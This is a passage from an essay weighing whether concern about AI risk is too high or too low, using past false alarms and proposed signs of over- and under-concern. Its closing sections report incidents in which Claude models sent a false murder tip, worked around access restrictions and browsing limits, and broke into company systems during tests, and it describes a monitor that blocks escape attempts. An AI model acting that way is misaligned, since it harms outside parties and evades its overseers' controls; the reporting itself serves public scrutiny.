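That conclusion depends on how the review defines a false alarm. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism was false, and it led some British parents to refuse the vaccine. The review doesn't count it because no government restricted the vaccine, but anyone studying *public* concern would. If all the unregulated alarms and uncertain cases were false too, the total would be 47 of 88, so the list is compatible with a false alarm rate of anywhere from 5% to 53%. The upper figure is too high, since the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

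*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) argued that Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had been too quick to call risks real in their original journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox said that, among other things, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes, so their criteria could classify a non-existent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but think the number of proven false alarms would remain small.

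The cases also came largely from books by critics of regulation, so they aren't a random sample of warnings. The review is a good test of whether those critics' examples are proven false alarms, and most aren't, but it can't show how often warnings in general turn out to be false.

Even a false alarm can be a reasonable response to the evidence. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Every new strain known at the time had led to a major epidemic. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion, so if the vaccine could prevent a repeat, the programme would pay for itself even if the chance of one was only about 3.5%.

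The pandemic never came. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because a rare neurological disease was more common among vaccinated people than among others. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

Ford's advisers had good reason to be worried, but they handled disagreement badly. One of them had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Others thought it would then take too long to distribute, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. British researchers had also infected six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms. The evidence supported preparing for a pandemic much more clearly than vaccinating everyone before one had begun.

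### Which past cases count

Anyone who calculates how often past warnings came true must first decide which warnings are similar enough to include. Mueller was looking for failed prophecies and chose predictions of war and national decline, while the European Environment Agency was looking for neglected warnings and chose dangers that governments had ignored. Neither selection could therefore have produced a very different result.

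In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) considers what share of species die out when a much more capable species arises, rather than how past warnings turned out. The evidence includes the large mammals that disappeared soon after humans reached new continents. By that comparison, humanity has a great deal to fear from superintelligent AI. But AI systems don't evolve in the wild or compete for prey, and people can choose how to build them, so this comparison may fit AI no better than Mueller's.

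One way to reduce the bias is to choose the warnings before looking at how they turned out. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects from fluoridated water to the pesticide DDT, and looked for early features that separated the true warnings from the false ones. He considered who first raised the alarm, what biases its main supporters had and how the media covered it. This is more useful than a single success rate because it gives people a reason to treat some warnings differently from others.

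The past warnings most relevant to AI may be those where specialists in the field were themselves alarmed. That would exclude the Large Hadron Collider but include the ozone layer, where the experts were right, and swine flu, where they were wrong. There are too few such cases to estimate reliably how often alarmed specialists turn out to be right.

### Warnings that prevented the harm

A warning that prevents a disaster can look like a false alarm. Suppose 40 of 100 warnings concern real dangers, and people act in time to prevent 30 of the 40 disasters. Someone who counted only the 10 disasters that happened would conclude that 90% of the warnings were false, when the true figure is 60%.

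The year 2000 computer bug is the most familiar example. To save memory, older programs stored years as two digits. A program working out the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 in 1999 and correctly get 34. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. The same error could affect interest payments, medical records and maintenance schedules. Some people expected planes to fall from the sky and nuclear missiles to launch themselves.

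Programmers spent years correcting software that could not handle dates in the year 2000, at a worldwide cost usually estimated at hundreds of billions of dollars. A United Nations centre monitored countries' progress, and Russia and the United States worked together to make sure a fault in an early-warning system would not start a war. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the problem had been a hoax.

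The Y2K bug was real. In Sheffield, an uncorrected program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. People dispute how much of the spending on the bug was necessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less to prepare than the United States or Britain but had few serious failures. Sceptics conclude that it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

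Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from fixes suppliers had already made for customers elsewhere. Both sides could be partly right. The first repairs, to banks and power grids, may have prevented enormous losses, while the last ones, to minor office systems, may have been a waste.

Expert and public concern about Y2K should also be judged differently. By late 1999, governments were fairly confident that the worst would not happen, because they knew what the fault was and how to correct it, yet some people were still stockpiling food. Programmers' concern had been useful for a decade, but much of the public's came after most of the work was done. AI differs from Y2K because nobody yet has a reliable method of controlling a superintelligence.

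A predicted harm may fail to occur because people acted on the warning, but some warnings were simply wrong. Some people warned that train travel would drive passengers insane, and it didn't, though nobody had done anything to prevent it. Anyone who claims that a warning worked needs to identify what people did in response and explain how that could have stopped the harm.

### Extinctions leave no record

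*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, which collects objections to worrying about AI, notes that the base rate for human extinction is zero but calls this only mildly reassuring. To see why, suppose the civilisations on 1,000 planets each have a 1% chance of destroying themselves in a given century, and those on another 1,000 each have a 50% chance. About 990 survive in the first group and 500 in the second. Historians on all 1,490 surviving planets would report that no prediction of extinction had ever come true, whether their risk had been 1% or 50%.

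Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety. If half of all civilisations faced a 1% risk of extinction and half faced a 50% risk, about two-thirds of the survivors would come from the safer group. Some argue that a surviving civilisation that didn't know its group could therefore conclude that it was probably in the safer one. Others object that nobody could observe their own extinction, so observing survival should not change anyone's mind. Even on the first view, survival is only weak evidence. It favours a 1% risk over a 50% risk by two to one and hardly distinguishes 1% from 5%.

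This flaw doesn't apply to predictions of smaller disasters. If chemical weapons had destroyed European civilisation, people on other continents would have recorded it, so Mueller can fairly count that prediction as a failure. People can also study disasters that nearly happened. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a malfunction. Incidents like this are evidence about the risk of nuclear war that a count of nuclear wars leaves out.

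### Nuclear power and the coal burned instead

A campaign can also do harm when its warnings are partly right. Opponents of nuclear power were right that reactors could have terrible accidents, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. But without nuclear power, electricity has to come from other sources, and Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* reports that fossil fuels kill far more people per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels.

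Germany provides the best evidence on what happens when a country closes its nuclear reactors. In 2000 its government agreed to phase out nuclear power by 2022, but a later government extended the reactors' lives. After the Fukushima accident, an estimated 250,000 people protested, and the government returned to roughly the original plan. It closed eight of the 17 reactors immediately and two more by the end of 2017.

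In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) used hourly data on power stations from 2010 to 2017 to train a machine learning model that predicted how much electricity each plant would produce with and without the closures. In the model, the closures reduced nuclear output by an average of 53 terawatt-hours (53 billion kilowatt-hours) a year. Additional hard coal generation replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest.

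Combining the extra output with published estimates of the harm from each plant's pollution, they calculated more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year:

| Effect of the closures | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution, at $7.9 million each | 8.7 |
| Damage to the climate | 1.8 |
| Higher costs of producing electricity | 1.6 |
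| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |

The death toll is less certain than the change in coal use. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors instead, their estimate of the cost of the deaths fell to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. The later journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, gives a total cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, well below the working paper's figure.

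Kharecha and Sato, in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, asked instead how many deaths Germany could have avoided between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal power rather than nuclear power by the same amount. They multiplied the lost nuclear output by an estimated 14 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power and subtracted the much smaller toll from nuclear power. The result was up to 4,600 deaths, or around 660 a year, with a range of 2,300 to 5,980 for the whole period. The annual figure is lower than the working paper's because they assumed that coal pollution was less deadly.

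The risk of a nuclear accident could still justify the closures if it was high enough. Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the chance of a disaster on the scale of Fukushima over the 21 years to 2032 would have to be about 33%, assuming the closures cost $12 billion a year and a disaster would cost $750 billion. At the published paper's lowest estimate of the closures' cost, the chance would have to be roughly 9%. They cite an estimate that the world has a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk over 21 years would be 1% at most.

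Estimates for the whole world are much more speculative. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that construction of new plants slowed sharply after Chernobyl, especially in democracies. It extended the pre-Chernobyl trend to estimate how many plants the world would otherwise have built, then used satellite measurements to estimate how much cleaner the air would have been. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, the shortfall was 389 plants, each of which could have saved more than 800,000 years of life, for a total of about 318 million.

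Makarin and colleagues caution against taking this total literally. The method assumes that the boom would have continued without Chernobyl, but Hansen and Tickner note that by late 1975 American utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 nuclear projects and cancelled nine, largely because of rising costs and slower growth in demand. Environmental campaigners were also not the only opponents of nuclear power. After Chernobyl, American politicians who received more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against it.

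Campaigners in the 1970s had less reason than Germany's leaders in 2011 to expect these deaths from coal pollution. In 1975 an official American study estimated the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per year of reactor operation, without fully allowing for human error. People knew that heavy smog could kill, but the major studies linking everyday levels of fine particles to early death came in the 1990s. By 2011 the evidence on air pollution was strong, and Germany could have closed its coal plants first. Yet 81% of Germans still supported the nuclear phase-out in 2015. A reactor accident is visible and has an obvious culprit, but nobody can identify which particular deaths a coal plant caused.

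### Golden rice and the price of delay

Opponents of genetically modified crops have also been accused of causing harm. Golden rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists developed a prototype of the rice in 1999, but strict rules and opposition from groups such as Greenpeace delayed it.

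Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* that India lost about 1.4 million disability-adjusted life years over a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. This measure includes time lived with blindness or illness as well as years lost to early death, so the figure is not a count of deaths.

"The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition" uses an economic model of when it makes sense to wait. Delay can be worth its cost if a decision can't be undone and better information is coming. The paper estimates that, for waiting to make sense, the government must have believed the dangers of golden rice amounted to at least $199 million a year. It does not measure the actual dangers. The paper calls this figure the economic power of the opposition, although the model can't show how much of the government's belief came from campaigners.

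In a later reply, *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) addressed two objections. The first was that farmers could not have grown the crop in 2002, the year the model assumes it became available, because breeders still had no commercial variety ready. They replied that experts had expected one by then and that regulation had slowed the breeding by making it very expensive to test several versions at once. This defence is only partly convincing, because experts are often too optimistic about new products. If the rice would not have been ready until 2012 even with lighter rules, almost none of the estimated loss would be due to the opposition.

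The second objection was that supplements and better diets could provide vitamin A without modified crops. The Philippines had reduced its deficiency without them. Wesseler and Zilberman answered that deficiency persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and that golden rice would be a cheap addition to other measures. A 2008 study had estimated that golden rice would cost $3 to $19 in India for each healthy year of life saved.

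Some of the opponents' claims were weak even when they made them. Greenpeace argued in 2005 that a two-year-old would have to eat about three kilograms of the rice a day, but that assumed the child got no vitamin A from other food. Newer varieties also contained much more beta-carotene. Uncertainty about the long-term effects of modified crops was more reasonable in 2000 than after another decade of use. Hansen and Tickner still classed the safety of such crops as unsettled, while Wesseler and Zilberman cited extensive reviews that had found no harm to human health.

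The Philippines approved golden rice for commercial growing in 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024. The revocation came long after the crop was ready, so the first objection doesn't apply to this delay. A general suspicion of modified crops held up a product whose likely benefits were unusually large, much as Bostrom fears that stigma could hold up useful AI.

### Why the ozone campaign went better

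The campaign to protect the ozone layer is the usual example of a proportionate response to a global danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups campaigned against spray cans, many consumers stopped buying them, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and they later strengthened the agreement to phase out CFCs completely.

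In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which nobody had regulated CFCs and production had grown by 3% a year. By 2065, two-thirds of the simulated world's ozone was gone. This probably exaggerates what the campaign against CFCs achieved, since governments would surely have acted at some point as the damage grew. But the danger was real. Critics were still dismissing it as a scare in the 1990s, and it is among the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed.

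The campaigners were uncertain when they called for action. The American aerosol ban came seven years before the discovery of the ozone hole, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had fully established what was causing the hole. But the campaigners had a specific chemical theory that researchers could test, and the early measures were cheap. People could use pump sprays or roll-on deodorants, and manufacturers developed other chemicals for refrigerators. The protocol also required regular reviews, so governments could adjust it as the evidence changed.

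Even this response had a side effect, since some of the replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too. The response was still far better than replacing nuclear power with coal, because the new chemicals did much less harm than the old ones.

Of the proposals to reduce AI risk, testing powerful models before release is most like the ozone measures, because people can keep using the systems they already have and the tests can become stricter or looser as researchers learn more. A long halt to development would offer no substitute for the systems it prevented, as pump sprays did for aerosol cans.

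## Signs proposed for too much concern and for too little

Historians can judge the ozone campaign by how it turned out, but people living through an alarm have only the signs visible at the time. Those who think fear of AI has gone too far cite calls for bans and attacks on buildings, while those who think it hasn't gone far enough cite accidents that AI companies discover months late. All of these things have happened, but they may show little about whether concern is too high or too low.

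### What makes a sign informative

A sign is evidence of excessive concern only if it is more likely when concern is excessive than when concern is fitting. Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper, thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, and sets aside for now the possibility that concern is too low. She then sees a march whose leaders want to ban AI. She guesses that she would see such a march 60% of the time if concern were excessive and 40% of the time if it were fitting. The chance that concern is excessive is now:

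**(0.5 × 60%) ÷ (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40%) = 60%**

The march has changed her estimate by only ten percentage points. If she would have seen it 60% of the time either way, it shouldn't change her estimate at all, however angry the marchers were.

| Chance of the sign if concern is excessive | Chance if concern is fitting | Ruth's estimate if she sees it | Her estimate if she looks and doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
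| 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |

The event in the bottom row rarely happens even in an overexcited country, so Ruth can learn almost nothing from its absence. If she did see it, it would be strong evidence that the country is overexcited.

Several weak signs can add up. Five independent signs as strong as the march would raise Ruth's confidence from 50% to 88%. But one dramatic week in the news can produce a march, a petition, a shouting senator and many headlines, which together are closer to one independent sign than to four. Ruth also has to decide what to look for before she looks, and count the signs that failed to appear. Otherwise she will find evidence for whichever view she prefers, because a country of more than 300 million people always contains some panic and some complacency.

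Nobody has measured these percentages, since there is no set of countries whose concern about AI is known to be excessive. They are still worth guessing at, because a person who can't explain why a sign would be rarer when concern is proportionate has no reason to treat it as a warning.

### Stigma and permanent bans

If nobody could say anything good about AI in public, that would be strong evidence of the overshoot Bostrom fears, because people can have well-founded worries about a technology and still praise it. People who want strict rules for nuclear reactors, for example, can still mention that reactors don't burn coal. This sign is clearly absent in the United States, where about a third of the people Quinnipiac telephoned in September said AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, and AI companies advertise constantly.

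Stigma could begin before it becomes that obvious. Pollsters could look for it by asking some people face to face and letting others answer anonymously. If many more people praised AI anonymously than face to face, some people would be hiding their views in person.

Demands for a permanent ban are a less useful sign of too much concern, because what they indicate depends on the size of the risk. If superintelligence were almost certain to kill everyone, people with proportionate concern would also demand a ban. Someone who puts the risk at 95% and someone who puts it at 0.1% will therefore interpret the same demand differently, and each will keep their original view.

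The conditions attached to a ban are more revealing. The strictest option in Quinnipiac's poll was a halt only until developers could show that powerful AI was safe, and even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to expect superintelligence eventually. If researchers met the campaigners' conditions and the campaigners still opposed lifting the ban, that would suggest too much concern, however large the original risk had been.

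### Rules that cost a lot and protect little

A rule that gives up benefits without reducing any danger is a mistake at every estimate of the risk, so even people who disagree about extinction can use it as a sign of too much concern. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) offers two possible examples. Limits on publishing AI models, meant to keep an autonomous system from spreading beyond human control, could interfere with rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Questionnaires about how a project might contribute to extinction could take researchers' time away from more pressing questions.

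Both examples were hypothetical, and the first is disputed. Someone who thinks a published model could escape human control would say the limits do reduce a danger. Ruth also can't call a rule useless just because nothing has gone wrong, any more than a town can call its flood wall useless in a dry year. She has to ask how the harm was expected to happen and whether the rule prevents it from happening that way.

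Even a confirmed case of useless rules would be only moderate evidence of too much concern, because such rules also come from haste, from lobbying by companies that want to burden their rivals, and from officials' need to be seen acting. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) expects less "compliance theatre" if laws target failures that inspectors can measure and companies no longer have to draft pledges about preventing doomsday. On that view, rules are useless because they target the wrong things, and they wouldn't necessarily improve if voters were less worried.

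### False claims and who corrects them

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) retells a Buddhist story in which a ripe fruit falls on a hare, and the hare decides that the Earth is ending. The other hares run, then the deer, and eventually the elephants, and none of them checks the first hare's evidence.

People alarmed about AI have their own uncorrected claims, such as that the average researcher sees a one-in-six chance of doom. Critics of the alarm make mistakes too. Some list GPT-2 as a failed prediction of extinction, although OpenAI's stated worry was misuse. Any debate this large produces errors, so a few are weak evidence that concern is disproportionate. They are stronger evidence if most of them err in the same direction.

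A fair test would be to take a random sample of articles and count the errors that exaggerate the danger and those that play it down. If 30 errors were split evenly, that would be evidence of careless journalism. If 27 of the 30 exaggerated the danger, and newspapers left those uncorrected while fixing the other three, excessive concern would be a much better explanation. The speed of correction matters as well. When the Forecasting Research Institute misdescribed some of its panel's answers, readers noticed and the institute fixed the text, as one would hope to see in a debate not driven by panic.

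### Distress and violence

Violence is a poor measure of how worried a population is, because it depends on very few people. The United States has roughly 265 million adults. If 38% are very concerned about AI and human survival, as Quinnipiac found, that is about 100 million people. If one in ten million of them became violent, there would be ten attackers. If half as many people were very concerned, there might be five attackers, and most news reports would look the same.

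Violence can also occur when few people are worried. Theodore Kaczynski killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against industrial technology, when few Americans shared his hatred of it. The attacks on the Amsterdam data centre and the Mila institute show that some opponents of AI have gone too far, but they are weak evidence about whether everyone else is too concerned.

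Severe distress is more widespread and therefore more informative, but it can be a proportionate response. A person who correctly believed that they had a 5% chance of dying in a catastrophe might well lose sleep. Distress suggests too much concern when it doesn't match the person's own beliefs, as when someone can't work because of a danger they put at one in a million. A survey could detect this mismatch only by asking the same people about both their distress and their estimate. Distress can also be excessive when the estimate is right, if it ruins the person's life without making anyone safer.

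### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of the alarm have argued for years that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. Richards and colleagues say this could happen because governments pass only a certain number of laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same problem. Richards and colleagues conclude that making extinction a global priority must take attention or resources away from protecting workers, protecting privacy or fighting biased decisions. They want research on extinction to continue, but at a lower priority.

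Jecker and colleagues add that extinction makes better headlines than unfairness, and that technology companies have a conflict of interest when they lead public debates about the ethics of their own products.

The amount of attention AI gets isn't necessarily fixed, though. A senator who reads about extinction may become interested in AI for the first time and later hold a hearing about deepfakes. That interest might take attention away from a subject unrelated to AI. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends this view.

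Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to make the critics' reasoning precise. In their reconstruction, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies keep public discussion on future risks.
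- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

These effects are then supposed to distract people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would in fact distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction was the cause. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted investors and frightened the public. The extra money could also pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. One member of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction, but readers can check this reasoning for themselves.

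#### What the experiments measured

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in experiments on individuals. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June, with nobody taking part twice. Each participant outside the control group read five headlines with opening paragraphs. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

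Headlines about catastrophe raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on beliefs about immediate harms. If fear of extinction distracts people from those harms, the numbers in the table should be negative.

| Belief about immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
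|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1–5 scale) | First | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI can cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely within ten years (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely within ten years (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact would be large (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact would be large (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

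A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four p-values would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck alone. The adjusted p-values allow for this.

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that clearly passes the threshold. The one decrease, in the second experiment, just misses it.

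The experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make readers less concerned about deepfakes. They are weaker evidence about attention, because people can rate every danger as serious, but a legislator with limited time can't give every danger full attention. The first two experiments also asked people to rank the risks, but the published test of distraction relies on the ratings.

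#### What happened to attention and money

Public interest in extinction from AI jumped in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause, and the experts' statement in May. If the total amount of public attention were fixed, interest in AI's present harms should have fallen.

An analysis of Google searches from January 2022 onwards looked for such a fall in 14 topics, including particular harms, critics of the industry and organisations that work on AI ethics. It tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. For ten topics it found no clear effect. Interest in copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of interest in extinction, and interest in "AI ethics" fell by about 0.1. Interest rose in the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, and in the Algorithmic Justice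 League, which campaigns against biased AI. These results are weak evidence against displacement, because a strong effect should have shown up in more topics, but other events could have driven any of the changes, such as the lawsuits that artists and writers were bringing at the time.

Funding also continued. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. But foundations plan their grants months ahead, so some of these decisions may predate the alarm.

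Governments differed in how much attention they gave to extreme risks from AI. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs alongside more extreme dangers. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other international bodies were already handling bias and misinformation, which is a reasonable defence only if those bodies were making progress.

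The British establishment was divided. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. But the committee accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out and noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

#### What the critics can still claim

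The dispute has therefore moved from individuals to institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, calls the question of distraction contested. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented social and environmental harms. The review accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that they don't settle who sets the agenda, who gets funding and whose expertise regulators call on.

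Kasirzadeh argues that the focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are fixing today's unreliable AI systems. Kasirzadeh and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical safety techniques. The review suggests that engineers hadn't been sidelined in the journals by then. It could still have happened in newspapers and parliaments, where Kasirzadeh thinks "AI safety" has come to mean preventing extinction.

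Other dramatic stories about AI compete for attention alongside extinction. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a paper on global health policy, describes a family of "strong" narratives that includes superintelligence, conscious machines, and AI as a powerful force transforming the world. Promises that AI will cure every disease may distract a health ministry from a faulty diagnostic tool as much as predictions of extinction would. A researcher who found that present harms were getting less attention would have to work out which of these stories was responsible.

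Suppose a regulator with 100 staff, all working on fraud and bias, moves 20 of them to catastrophic risks, and fraud cases take longer as a result. This displacement is a sign of excessive concern only if the 20 people would have done more good where they were. If the risk of catastrophe is anywhere near Ruth's 5%, moving them may have been overdue. So evidence of displacement can't settle whether people are too worried about extinction unless someone also estimates how much good each kind of work does. Much of the disagreement about distraction is about those estimates.

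### Safety budgets and stated probabilities

People who think concern is too low often start by pointing out that far less money goes to AI safety than to building AI. In 2023 Britain announced an initial £100 million (about $125 million) for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, roughly half of one per cent of that year's $25.2 billion in generative AI funding. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, around 2% of all AI research. Companies' own safety spending is harder to establish, partly because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

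But we should expect a small ratio whether or not concern is fitting. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package, which passes a cost-benefit test on almost any expert's estimate, would cost at most $10 billion over a decade. That is $1 billion a year, or 4% of the 2023 investment, and investors have put in far more since. A government that did exactly what the package recommended would still spend far less than the industry. If Ruth would see a lopsided ratio 95% of the time when concern is too low and 90% of the time when it is fitting, seeing one raises her probability that concern is too low from 50% to only 51%.

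Good projects that can't find funding would be better evidence of too little concern. If concern were proportionate, it would be hard to explain why researchers with a promising way to detect dangerous behaviour in AI systems had to give up for lack of money when both sceptics and worried experts agreed that the work was worth its cost.

A more pointed accusation is that AI companies don't act as if they believe their own risk estimates. At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Few people would board an aeroplane with a 25% chance of crashing, yet his company continues to build more powerful models.

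Richards and colleagues argue for calm from the same mismatch between researchers' words and actions that others cite as proof of recklessness. They ask why researchers wouldn't stop all AI research now if they really thought extinction plausible. Since most researchers keep working and don't want AI regulated like nuclear power, Richards and colleagues infer that they privately consider extinction a distant prospect.

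An AI company's decision to keep building can't show whether it sincerely believes its stated probability of disaster. Suppose a careful company believes there is a 25% chance of disaster if it stays in the race and a 26% chance if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. Continuing to build is consistent with that belief, however terrible the odds. But the belief is also convenient, and a company can persuade itself of it too easily.

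Companies can't cite competition as a reason to oppose a rule that binds every competitor, so their attitudes to such rules are a better test of how seriously they take the danger. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the statement on extinction risk the year before. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, and a company can take a danger seriously and still dislike a particular bill. But if a company opposed every binding proposal at every level of government, the simplest explanation would be that it considered the danger small or somebody else's problem. The employees who asked for tools to pace development did better on this test.

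### Accidents discovered late

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude used the site's form to say it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

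The police learned of the false tip from Anthropic on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the event. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it. The delay includes the time Anthropic took to notice the tip, which suggests weak monitoring, and the time it then took to tell anyone, which suggests a lack of urgency.

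Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call to the police, describes other cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. The company called the real-world impact minimal and considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed over the summer.

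Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reported in July that Claude had hacked three companies during tests and that two of them hadn't noticed. Anthropic had found the break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the tests' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

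Late discovery is among the better signs of too little concern. A company that took the danger seriously enough would presumably learn within days, rather than after seven months, that its model had broken into someone's computers. Although a mistake led to the break-ins, the model was also at fault. Anthropic found that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task.

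Counting incidents would be misleading because the count rises when people look harder. A company that never checked its transcripts would have had nothing to report in October and would have seemed safer. The delay between an event and its discovery is a fairer measure, and the trend in that delay is fairer still. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time system, built since then, that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It could cut the delay for that kind of behaviour from months to seconds. It might not have caught the murder tip, because the task itself had sent Claude to public web pages.

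These cases also bear on only one sense of concern in one group of people. They suggest that a laboratory paid too little attention to what its models were doing, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the public fears extinction too little. An unread form on a police website, for example, shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction by much.

### Broken promises and missing laws

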